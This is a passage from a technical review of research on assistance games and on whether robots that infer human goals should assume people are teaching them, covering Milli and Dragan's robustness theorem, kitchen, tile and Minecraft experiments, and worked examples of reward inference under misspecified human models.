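At β = 5, the second pair succeeds more than twice as often as the first, and it even beats a literal pair with a perfectly rational human. At β = 1, both pairs do about as well as a robot that picks one of the four recipes at random and then cooks it without mistakes. A person who chooses that erratically can't signal reliably, so a pragmatic robot has little to interpret.

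The table shows how well each pair does when the robot's model of the human is right, because Fisac and colleagues simulated each human with the same model that her robot assumed. Real people may reason differently, and a robot can't observe their β directly.

The comparison also changes both players at once, so the gap of 52 percentage points at β = 5 combines the benefit of a human who teaches with the benefit of a robot that expects to be taught. To separate these benefits, researchers would need to pair each kind of human with each kind of robot.

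Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went some way towards this in a similar kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. They trained robots on different models of the human and tested each one with different simulated humans. On average across the robots, pairs with a pedagogic human made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when she was only noisily rational. Pairs with a literal human succeeded about 70% of the time if she was perfectly rational and about 40% if she was noisily rational. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the human's teaching, as it did in the tile experiments.

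### What a literal robot can't learn

Teaching is sometimes useless unless the robot is pragmatic, as an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows. A human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

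A literal human who wants the wide shape always puts her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position is correct, so she chooses each half the time. If b is the literal robot's initial probability for the wide shape, then after seeing a block at the side it believes in the wide shape with probability

b / (b + (1 − b) / 2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If the robot starts out giving the wide shape a 20% chance, it ends at 33%. It still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and put the last block at the side. Neither move gets her the wide shape. This happens whenever the robot starts below one third, and assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the formula already assumes a perfectly rational one.

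A pragmatic robot also considers why the person chose one position over the other. Someone who wants the tall shape can foresee that a block on top would make a literal robot certain, while a block at the side would leave it in some doubt. If there is any chance that the robot will act on that doubt, she does better to put the block on top. She loses nothing by doing so, since either position is equally good for the tall shape. The pragmatic robot therefore concludes that a block at the side means she wants the wide shape.

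Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in any game where each goal ends up with its own actions and signalling carries no penalty. Their method is as quick as planning for a robot that already knows the goal. But the robot becomes certain of the goal only if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 20%, and the human imagines a literal robot that chooses its moves at β = 1. If she then places a block at the side, the pragmatic robot's probability for the wide shape rises to 71% if her own β is 5. If her β is 1, it rises only to 31%, so it too builds the tall shape.

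They describe the literal robot as incorrigible in the short term, because nothing the human does at this point can change the outcome. In their view, a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even when its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. But this responsiveness can work against a literal human. If she wants the tall shape but happens to start at the side, the pragmatic robot will build the wide one, while a literal robot that expected the tall shape would have built it.

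### Red and blue buttons

The equations for this game, like those for teacher and learner, can have several solutions, so even two players who reason perfectly may misunderstand each other. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a red button and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red object or a blue one. The obvious convention is that each button means the object of the same colour, but the reverse works equally well if both players expect it. Both conventions are equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone, and both satisfy the equations equally well.

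If the players adopt different conventions, the robot fetches the wrong object every time. A robot that ignored the buttons and guessed would be right half the time.

People often settle such cases by choosing the option that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called these options focal points, and noon is a common one for two people who have to meet but haven't agreed on a time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that the literal human can serve as a focal point for actions. If both players begin from what she would do and reason upwards, they arrive at the same convention, as in the block example. This works only if the literal human's behaviour differs at least slightly between the goals. Pressing a button achieves nothing unless the robot responds, so a literal human has no reason to press one rather than the other, and the players need something outside the model to start from,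 such as the matching colours.

The human and the robot could also learn a convention by playing repeatedly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods for this with a proven guarantee. What the human wants can change from round to round, and the robot sees only her action and, afterwards, the reward they both received. In the long run, the pair earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The pair learn faster if they agree beforehand on a code that lets her use a sequence of actions to tell the robot to change its policy.

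The guarantee applies only if the human follows her part of the method and the assistant sees how well each round went, so that it can drop a mistaken interpretation. A robot that sees the result only after dinner is ready has far fewer chances to do so.

### Faster solutions and a first test with people

The early games were tiny because solving them took so much computation. A planner that controls both players has to consider every rule the human could follow, where a rule gives one action for each thing she might want. With three actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 rules at every step, and the planner has to combine each one with each of the robot's actions.

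Malik and colleagues avoided this by using the fact that the human knows what she wants. Once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each of her actions, it can work out her best action for each recipe separately and ignore the other rules. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the time for an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four or more recipes, while the new one handled up to six in less than half a second. The new method also works with models of human choice other than the softmax rule, provided her choices depend on the values of her options.

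In one of their solutions, the human wants either a sandwich, which needs bread and meat, or a soup, which needs bread, meat and tomatoes. The robot prepares meat first. If the human wants soup, she then prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, because bread would fit either recipe. Waiting meant soup in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example, but here it means a sandwich, because its meaning depends on what she would have done if she wanted the other dish. A real person who wanted a sandwich might well start with the bread.

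To see what real people do, Malik and colleagues ran a pilot with 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots, once with each robot for every number of recipes from two to five. The researchers described the pragmatic robot to them as a "student" that expected them to teach it, and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching.

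The pragmatic robot did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no clear difference with two, three or four. The overall difference was just short of statistical significance. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot, and some described the literal one as unintelligent.

Many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both robots. One reported picking ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If they remembered correctly, most of the difference came from how the robot interpreted their behaviour, a comparison missing from the four-recipe table. But each robot had only 12 trials with five recipes, and each task lasted only two steps, so this is weak evidence for a general advantage.

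### Simulated teachers and learners

*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) later paired both kinds of teacher with both kinds of learner, using artificial agents in both roles. In its game, the agents draw two coloured balls from a bucket. Drawing orange then orange, or pink then orange, achieves goal 1, while drawing orange then pink achieves both goals 1 and 2. A pedagogical tutor showing goal 1 therefore draws pink then orange, because the pink ball makes the goal clear from the first draw.

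Most of the balls in the bucket are purple, and purple balls are useless. If the tutor keeps avoiding them, the pragmatic learner infers this. The inference helped when the tutor was pedagogical, and the pairing of a pedagogical tutor with a pragmatic learner did best of the four.

The same team built a harder test with simulated robot arms, three blocks and 35 possible goals. Suppose a red and a green block are close together, a blue one is further away, and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". If it moves the blue block to the green one, the learner may think the goal was to put blue next to red. A pedagogical teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead. When one demonstration could fit two goals, ordinary teachers gave ambiguous demonstrations 64% of the time and pedagogical teachers did so 9% of the time.

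Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, scored each pair by multiplying how often the learner recognised the teacher's goal by how often it could achieve a goal itself:

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
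| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, making the learner pragmatic helped more than making the teacher pedagogical, which seems to reverse the pattern in Malik and colleagues' kitchen task. But "pragmatic" means something different here, because this learner has no model of the teacher. It practises on its own and gets an extra reward whenever it can tell from its own movements which goal it was pursuing. It therefore learns to move differently for different goals, and then uses its own habits to interpret the teacher's movements. That explains why it improved even with a teacher who made no effort to be clear. The experiment supports this way of training, but it doesn't show that a robot should assume people are teaching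 it.

The teacher also told the learner whether it had guessed the goal of each demonstration correctly, and the learner kept only the demonstrations it got right. A household robot may not get this feedback.

### Ten to the four hundred possible goals

More recent assistants solve much larger games, but with different methods. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft in which an assistant tries to help a person build a house whose design only she can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next actions, and plans its own actions by searching through possible futures.

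Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human and train the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, rather than looking for an equilibrium between two players who reason about each other. The assistant learns whatever habits the human model already has, so it has no convention to choose.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour. Two assumed that people choose actions for the reward, one with added randomness that approximates the softmax rule. Both predicted people's actions poorly and built too fast, finishing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. An experienced player helped in half of these sessions, so the recordings also captured how people behave with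 an assistant.

This is a problem for the kitchen results, because Fisac and colleagues' robot uses the softmax rule to judge how surprising it is when someone waits. If the rule predicts ordinary building badly, a robot shouldn't draw confident conclusions when someone departs slightly from its predictions. Adding a motive to teach wouldn't correct the rule's other errors about people.

With the chosen model simulating the human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues then asked 16 people to build a house alone and with each of three assistants. The participants needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

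Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others itself. Laidlaw and colleagues list understanding pragmatic communication among the abilities that emerged in training. Their study compares ways of training an assistant, so it doesn't measure how much this ability contributed. But it shows that an assistant can learn to treat one broken block as a message about the whole wall, even if its designers don't assume that people are pedagogic.

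The kitchen games ruled out language, which gives an assistant another way to resolve its doubts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a conversational assistance game in which the agent can ask the user what she wants. The reward penalizes both wrong help and the effort of reading and answering a question. As in the Minecraft game, the agent plans using a fixed model of the user. In the kitchen, such an agent could ask "Soup or salad?" whenever a wrong guess was likely to be worse for her than the question.

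## Which error costs more: the robustness argument

A literal robot assumes that the person it learns from is only doing the task, while a pragmatic robot assumes that she is teaching the robot. Either assumption can be wrong. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game that meets three conditions, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is only doing the task does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes she is teaching.

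Engineers often can't tell which kind of person a robot will meet. Milli and Dragan warn against replacing the problem of writing down what people want with the equally hard problem of describing exactly how they behave.

### Three premises and a ranking

U(H, R) is the average payoff when a human H works with a robot R. The human is either literal (H₀) or pedagogic (H₁). The literal robot R₀ is designed for H₀, and the pragmatic robot R₁ is designed for H₁.

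The theorem assumes that the human and the robot share one payoff, which can be the reward they earn, as in CIRL, or the accuracy of the robot's inference. It also assumes that each robot makes a best response to the human it expects, meaning that no other robot would do better with her. Finally, it assumes that the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human, who isn't teaching, does. She can be an imperfect or even irrational teacher as long as this condition holds.

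The ranking takes three lines:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.

U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with the literal robot.

U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

From best to worst, the pairs are therefore pragmatic robot with pedagogic human, literal robot with pedagogic human, literal robot with literal human, and pragmatic robot with literal human. A literal robot that mistakes a teacher for someone only doing the task does at least as well as it would with the person it expected, while a pragmatic robot that makes the opposite mistake is in a pair that does no better than any other. The same proof works further up the chain, for example with a human who teaches the pragmatic robot and a robot that expects her to.

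### Grass or pavement

Milli and Dragan illustrate the two mistakes with a robot that watches someone walk to a goal. The robot knows that people may use the pavement, but not whether they may walk on the grass. Suppose it starts with even odds that they may. If grass is allowed, both routes are equally good, and a literal human takes each half the time. If grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement.

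If she walks on the grass, the robot knows that grass is allowed. If she takes the pavement, the literal robot believes that grass is forbidden with probability 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

Now suppose that she is teaching, and chooses each route in proportion to the probability that the literal robot would assign to the truth after seeing her take it. This is the teacher's equation from Shafto and colleagues' model with β = 1. If grass is allowed, the robot would assign the truth probability 1 after seeing her walk on the grass, but only 1/3 after seeing her take the pavement. She therefore takes the pavement with probability (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/4. A pragmatic robot that expects this and sees her on the pavement assigns probability 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5 to grass being forbidden.

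The pragmatic robot reads too much into the pavement when the human is literal, and the literal robot reads too little into it when the human is pedagogic. To compare these errors we need a payoff, which Milli and Dragan don't give for this example. A convenient choice is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the robot gives to the truth, as in the informative speaker's utility. A robot gets the best average log score by reporting the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, so each robot is a best response to the human it expects.

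For the literal pair, there is a 1/4 chance that grass is allowed but she takes the pavement, which scores ln(1/3), or −1.10. There is a 1/2 chance that grass is forbidden, which scores ln(2/3), or −0.41. In the remaining quarter of cases, she walks on the grass and the robot scores 0. The average is −0.477. The same sum for each pair gives:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | −0.477 | −0.340 |
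| Pragmatic robot | −0.514 | −0.313 |

The scores follow the theorem's ranking, and most of the difference comes from the human. If she starts teaching while the robot remains literal, the score rises by 0.137. Making the robot pragmatic as well adds only 0.027.

In Milli and Dragan's version of the example, the pedagogic human always walks on the grass when it is allowed, so a pragmatic robot that sees her on the pavement is certain that grass is forbidden. If grass is allowed and she is a literal human who happened to choose the pavement, the robot has given the truth a probability of zero, and its log score is minus infinity. The more reliable a robot expects its teacher to be, the worse its score can be when the human is not teaching.

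### Worst case and regret

The theorem guarantees that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's. Both do worst with a literal human; in the grass example, the literal robot then scores −0.477 and the pragmatic robot −0.514. Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal robot may be safer.

But an engineer chooses the robot, not the human. The ranking compares a literal robot facing a teacher with a pragmatic robot facing someone who isn't teaching, and part of the difference is that teachers are more informative. For a given person, the engineer needs to know each robot's regret, which is how much worse it does than the robot that suits that person. The theorem doesn't determine this, and the regret calculations below go beyond Milli and Dragan's paper.

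In the grass example, the literal robot's regret with a pedagogic human is 0.340 − 0.313 = 0.027. The pragmatic robot's regret with a literal human is 0.514 − 0.477 = 0.037. If p is the probability that the human is pedagogic, the two robots do equally well on average when

p × 0.0273 = (1 − p) × 0.0365

which gives p = 0.57. The pragmatic robot is the better bet only if the chance of meeting a teacher is above about 57%.

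This break-even probability depends on the payoff as well as on the people. If the robot only has to guess whether grass is allowed, both robots guess "allowed" when they see her on the grass and "forbidden" when they see her on the pavement. They are right 75% of the time with a literal human and 87.5% of the time with a pedagogic one, so mistaking one kind of human for the other doesn't make their guesses less accurate.

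The comparison changes when a robot has to act on its belief. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short cut across the grass, which gains 3 points if grass is allowed and loses 1 if it is forbidden. The robot should cross whenever it gives "allowed" a probability above 1/4. After seeing the human on the pavement, the literal robot gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3 and crosses, while the pragmatic robot gives it 1/5 and goes round. The literal robot earns 1 point on average with either human. The pragmatic robot earns 1.125 with a pedagogic human and 0.75 with a literal one, so it does better than the literal robot only if the chance that the human is pedagogic is above 67%. That threshold would be 40% if the short cut gained 2.5 points and 86% if it gained 3.5. If the gain were below 2 points or above 4, the two robots would behave identically.

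The case for the pragmatic robot is much stronger when an action has no value except as a signal. A literal human has no reason to press one of Fisac and colleagues' red and blue buttons rather than the other, so any robot, literal or pragmatic, fetches the right object for her half the time. With a human who uses red to mean red, a pragmatic robot that assumes this convention is always right, while a literal robot still has to guess. The pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice if there is any chance that the human uses this convention, unless people might use the reverse one. This assumes that only the fetched object counts. Under the log score, a robot that became certain because of a random press would be penalised heavily when it was wrong.

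Lazarski and Fernández Fisac claim, in direct answer to Milli and Dragan, that pragmatic robots give people more control. Their block-building game shows how both this claim and the theorem can be true. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, and everyone chooses perfectly. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time with both literal and pedagogic humans. The pragmatic robot is right 100% of the time with pedagogic humans but only 60% of the time with literal ones, because half of the literal humans who want the tall shape start at the side. People who want the wide shape can get it only from the pragmatic robot, but that robot fails twice as many literal humans overall as the literal robot does. The break-even probability that a human is pedagogic is 50% in this case. It would be 78% if only 10% of people wanted the wide shape, and 14% if 30% did.

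A robot can also hedge by giving equal odds to a literal and a pedagogic human. In the grass example, this robot expects someone to take the pavement 3/8 of the time when grass is allowed. After seeing her on the pavement, it assigns a probability of 8/11, or 73%, to grass being forbidden. Its regret is below 0.01 with either human, so an engineer who wants to avoid a large regret should choose it. Its worst score, −0.484, is still slightly lower than the literal robot's, so an engineer who cares only about the worst case should choose the literal robot.

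### When the premises fail

People don't always share the robot's payoff. Suppose the robot is allowed on a lawn, but a neighbour would rather keep it off and so always takes the pavement. Like a teacher, she knows what the robot will infer, but she uses this to mislead it. The literal robot ends up 67% sure that the grass is forbidden. The pragmatic robot ends up 80% sure, because it assumes she is trying to help.

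*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* considers a more ordinary case, in which paid data annotators put in only as much effort as their pay makes worthwhile.

The simulations in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) set these annotators' effort at only 25 to 75% of what the employer's model predicted. The employer's scheme of bonuses and audits still did better than methods that ignored incentives, so an inaccurate model of people's strategy was better than no model. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan, because the theorem doesn't apply when the annotator and the employer want different things.

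Even when both sides want the same thing, all three lines of the proof have to use the same payoff. A person who walks back and forth to show that a tile is safe may improve the robot's accuracy but lower the total reward, if her extra steps are penalised. The premise about improvement would then hold if the payoff is accuracy, but not if it is total reward.

The premise that the robot makes a best response is also demanding, because it requires the correct frequency of each reward function, an exact model of the expected human and a computation of the consequences. Learners that are still being trained are far from meeting these requirements. In Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' experiment with simulated robot arms, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one even with ordinary teachers, which reverses the last line of the ranking. After 100 demonstrations per goal, it recognised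 these teachers' goals 61% of the time, against 31% for the literal learner. Both learners interpreted the teacher using their own partly trained behaviour, so the literal learner was not a best response to any teacher.

The premise about the human can fail even in standard models of teaching. Suppose people who want tea go to the kettle 98% of the time, people who want a biscuit go to the tin 98% of the time, and both dawdle the other 2%. A literal robot that sees someone at the kettle is certain she wants tea, and one that sees her dawdle still gives tea a probability of 1/2. A teacher who wants tea and chooses actions in proportion to the robot's resulting belief in the truth gives the kettle a weight of 1 and dawdling a weight of 1/2. She therefore dawdles a third of the time and tells the robot far less than someone who only wants tea. The pragmatic robot with a literal human scores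 −0.014 and the literal robot with a pedagogic human scores −0.231, which reverses the ranking of the two mistaken pairs.

In the RSA model too, extra rounds of reasoning can make communication worse. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that only the speaker's updates can lower the expected utility, and that they can't do so if she starts out choosing as randomly as the meanings of the words allow. The tea drinker, however, starts out far from random. The failure may lie in the formula rather than in people, since a real teacher probably wouldn't dawdle to make a point.

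Real teachers have a different difficulty, which is knowing what the robot will infer. Wang and colleagues offer some reassurance about small misunderstandings. Once two cooperating parties realise that their assumptions differ, they can approximately correct their plan without working it out again. This doesn't help a robot that mistakes someone for a teacher, because the result concerns parties who are cooperating and disagree slightly about the background.

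### People who fit neither model

The theorem compares two idealised humans, and a real person may not match either. Theorists have since studied how far a person's behaviour can depart from the learner's model of it before the learner infers the wrong reward function.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that has unlimited data and picks a reward function that would, under its model, produce exactly the behaviour it sees. They ask whether the same behaviour is best under this reward function as under the true one. It is if the learner assumes the softmax rule and the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often, but a learner that assumes perfect choices has this guarantee only if the person behaves exactly as it assumes.

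A stricter test requires the learned reward function to rank all possible ways of behaving in the right order. Under this test, the only error the softmax learner tolerates is a wrong β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong β only rescales the reward function, which makes the error fairly harmless. The resulting shortfall grows with the square of the mismatch, so small errors in β do little harm. A wrong discount factor is worse, and Skalse and Abate show that in general it can lead the standard models to recommend the wrong behaviour.

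A teacher can easily fall outside these limits. When grass is allowed, grass and pavement are equally good, but the pedagogic human takes the grass three-quarters of the time. A literal learner that considered every possible reward function would eventually conclude that she enjoys walking on grass. Milli and Dragan's robot avoids this only because it considers just two. So a literal robot is safe with people who teach with its inferences in mind, as the theorem assumes, and who would change their behaviour if it misled the robot, but not necessarily with other teachers.

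Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that in the worst case a nearly correct model of a person can lead to a badly wrong reward function. For any model, any margin of error and any demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a person who stays within that margin of the model in every situation, yet the learner infers a reward function whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The construction is artificial, since it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and the researchers think such cases are unlikely in practice.

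Hong and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If the probabilities of people's actions vary smoothly enough with the reward, the average squared error in the reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that if increasing a reward makes an action less attractive, increasing that reward further can't make the action more attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. Many common biases satisfy the condition, though the paper gives a simple navigation task that violates it.

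They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the actual probability of the person's actions and the probability the model gives them. By this measure, the two mistakes in the grass example are almost the same size. When grass is allowed, the divergence is 0.131 for a literal robot with a pedagogic human and 0.144 for a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The large gap in scores therefore comes mainly from how much the teacher reveals, not from one robot having a much worse model.

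Neither robot is safe if people have biases that both models leave out. *Human irrationality* compared learners that knew a simulated person's bias with learners that always assumed the softmax rule. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the differences between biases. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she doesn't consider a larger one further away. A softmax learner concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. More data wouldn't correct this, because a learner with the wrong model of behaviour can arrive at a well-defined reward function that isn't the person's own, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out.

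In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk on these results, Dragan (2023) called the softmax model completely wrong but sometimes useful, and thought the smoothness condition was probably not quite true of people. Dragan concluded that better models of people will probably lead to better reward functions.

"Better" has to mean better for inference, however. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be more accurate at predicting what people do and still be less accurate at inferring what they want. Their proof uses nine observations of two types of person. The model that predicts best gives the exact frequency of each action for each type, but it infers less accurately than a rival that gets some of these frequencies wrong. It does worse because the learner assumes that both types are equally common when one is twice as common as the other, and the rival's error happens to cancel that mistake. With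 the right prior, the accurate model would do just as well. Even with the right prior, the better predictor can be worse at inference if both models are imperfect, because the other model's errors may be on actions that reveal nothing about what the person wants.

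## Testing both robots on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan's theorem assumes that the pragmatic robot has an exact model of how a teacher behaves, but a real robot would have at best a good approximation. To see how much this matters, Milli and Dragan tested both robots on walks that people had taken across the grid of coloured tiles. On some walks people were only doing the task, and on others they were also showing a partner which colours were safe. The walks came from the 2016 experiment by Ho and colleagues, so none of the walkers had a robot in mind.

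### Four models on one grid

Milli and Dragan took their models and settings from the 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues. The literal human and the literal robot are the same as in ordinary IRL. At each step, the human chooses an action a with the softmax probability P_L(a | R). The robot first gives each of the eight reward functions a probability of 1/8, then updates this belief, b, after every step.

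The pedagogic human plans with the combined reward from the 2018 paper, which adds κ times any rise in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. If Q⁺(a, b) is the value of an action under this combined reward, the other two models are:

Pedagogic human: P_P(a | R, b) ∝ exp(Q⁺(a, b) / τ_P)

Pragmatic robot: c′(R) ∝ P_P(a | R, b) · c(R)

Here τ_P is her temperature and c is the pragmatic robot's own belief. The pragmatic robot must also track b, because a step onto an orange tile may teach a literal robot a lot early in the walk and almost nothing later.

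Without discounting, the bonuses over a whole walk add up to κ times the total rise in the literal robot's belief, which starts at 1/8 and can reach at most 1. At κ = 10, the value that Ho and colleagues used in their later simulations, a walk that raises the belief to 1 earns 8.75 points in bonuses. That is slightly less than the reward for reaching the goal, and enough to offset the penalty for stepping on four dangerous tiles.

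Ho and colleagues chose the 2018 settings so that simulated walks looked like people's walks. Their simulated doer has a temperature of 0.08, so it almost never takes a step that is 2 points worse than the alternative. But their simulated teacher models a literal observer who assumes a temperature of 3, at which people avoid such a step only 66% of the time. An observer who expects such erratic behaviour learns little from any one step, so the teacher has a reason to repeat itself, as the real teachers did when they looped over safe tiles.

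At the end of each walk, the robot's guess is the reward function to which it assigns the highest probability. Its accuracy is the share of walks for which this guess is right. The guess must be right about all three colours, so random guessing would succeed one time in eight.

### The advantage disappears with real teachers

When Milli and Dragan generated the walks from the pedagogic model itself, the pragmatic robot was right nearly every time and beat the literal robot, as the theorem predicts. With real people it lost this advantage. From most to least accurate, the pairs came out as follows:

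| Place | Order in the theorem | Order with real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | Literal robot, showing group |
| 2 | Literal robot, pedagogic human | Pragmatic robot, showing group |
| 3 | Literal robot, literal human | Literal robot, doing group |
| 4 | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Pragmatic robot, doing group |

The results supported the theorem's main claim. The pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that expecting to be taught gave the pragmatic robot no detectable advantage.

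In these data, the literal robot was at least as accurate with both groups, so an engineer's choice of robot wouldn't depend on how common teachers are, though in theory it does.

The proof fails at its first line, the claim that the pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human. Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot was the best response only to a model of that human. The model predicted the showing group's steps better than the literal model did, but a robot that used it still inferred no more from those steps than the literal robot did.

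### Teachers who only do the task

Milli and Dragan's first guess at a cause was that people who are trying to teach don't always do so. They checked which of the two human models better described each person. The literal model fit 89.7% of the doing group better, but the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of the showing group better. The other 30% of the showing group walked more like people who were just heading for the goal, even though they stood to earn money by teaching.

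To see how this would affect the robots, they simulated a showing group that followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time and the literal model the rest of the time. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Since 30% of the walks were literal, the pragmatic robot must have got about a third of those wrong.

People might also switch between teaching and doing within a single walk. Milli and Dragan modelled this by mixing the two models at every step:

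P_mix(a) = α · P_P(a) + (1 − α) · P_L(a)

When Milli and Dragan used a single α for the whole showing group, an even mixture (α = 0.5) fitted best. In a simulation with this mixture, the pragmatic robot was still right 97% of the time. This is better than the 90% above, presumably because someone who teaches at half of her steps still gives the robot some help on every walk. But the best α varied a lot from person to person, with some clustering at high and low values. In a simulation with these individual values, the pragmatic robot's accuracy again fell to 90%, and the literal robot's again stayed the same.

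Ho and colleagues found similar variation when they fitted their own model to each walker for the 2020 paper. In the showing group, κ averaged 5.31 with a standard error of 1.35, which implies a standard deviation of about 7.3 across the 29 people. Since κ can't be negative, a spread that large means a few people cared a great deal about teaching and many cared little.

But the even mixture isn't good evidence that people alternate. Milli and Dragan were surprised to find that a model with just 1% of the other mixed in fitted far better than either pure model. This could easily happen if each model gives a few of people's steps almost no probability. Suppose the literal model gives one step in a walk of 20 a probability of one in a billion, and the pedagogic model gives it 1/2. Adding 1% of the pedagogic model raises the probability of that step to about 0.005, and lowers the probability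 of each of the other 19 steps by at most 1%. The whole walk becomes about four million times as probable. So the improvement may show only that both pure models make overconfident predictions.

Individual variation also explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal robot in simulation, but it was not more accurate with real teachers. Milli and Dragan conclude that people depart from the pedagogic model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot is more robust to them. They consider this robustness a stronger reason to build a literal robot than the variation they could measure.

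Perhaps real teachers leave out more than the model expects. Suppose the pragmatic robot believes that a teacher visits 90% of the safe colours and 5% of the dangerous ones. If she never steps on purple, the odds that purple is dangerous are 0.95 to 0.10, or 9.5 to 1. If real teachers visit only 60% of the safe colours, the correct odds are 0.95 to 0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. This mistake alone would make the robot overconfident without changing its guess. But if the rest of her walk favours "safe" by 3 to 1, purple is probably safe, and the robot concludes that it is probably dangerous.

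The two robots may also have differed in how much noise their models allowed for. The 2018 settings use a temperature of 3 for the literal observer and a temperature of 1 for the teacher's choices in the pragmatic observer's model. A step worth 2 points less than the alternative has a 34% chance under the first setting and a 12% chance under the second. If Milli and Dragan kept both values, their literal robot gave odd steps a higher probability for a reason unrelated to teaching. A pragmatic robot with a higher temperature might have done better.

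This experiment is too narrow to support conclusions about all pragmatic robots. It used one small grid, eight possible reward functions and one model of teaching, whose settings other researchers had chosen for a different purpose. The teachers were addressing a human partner, and they might have taught a robot differently. The robots only watched, so the experiment doesn't test the kitchen games, in which a person can see what the robot is doing and correct it.

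### Better prediction, worse inference

To improve the pragmatic robot, Milli and Dragan gave it the mixture model, which predicts teachers' steps much better than the pure pedagogic model does, but the robot became no more accurate. Allowing for both kinds of human worked well in the example of the grass and the pavement, where everyone was one kind or the other, but real teachers apparently differ from both.

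A better prediction of behaviour can even make inference worse, and the nine observations in Milli and Dragan's proof of this are easiest to follow as a story about a kitchen. Three people want tea and six want coffee. A robot sees each of them go to the kettle, the fridge or the coffee machine, and it has two models of how they choose:

| | Kettle | Fridge | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the three tea drinkers did | 2 | 1 | 0 |
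| What the six coffee drinkers did | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, tea | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, coffee | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, tea | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, coffee | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

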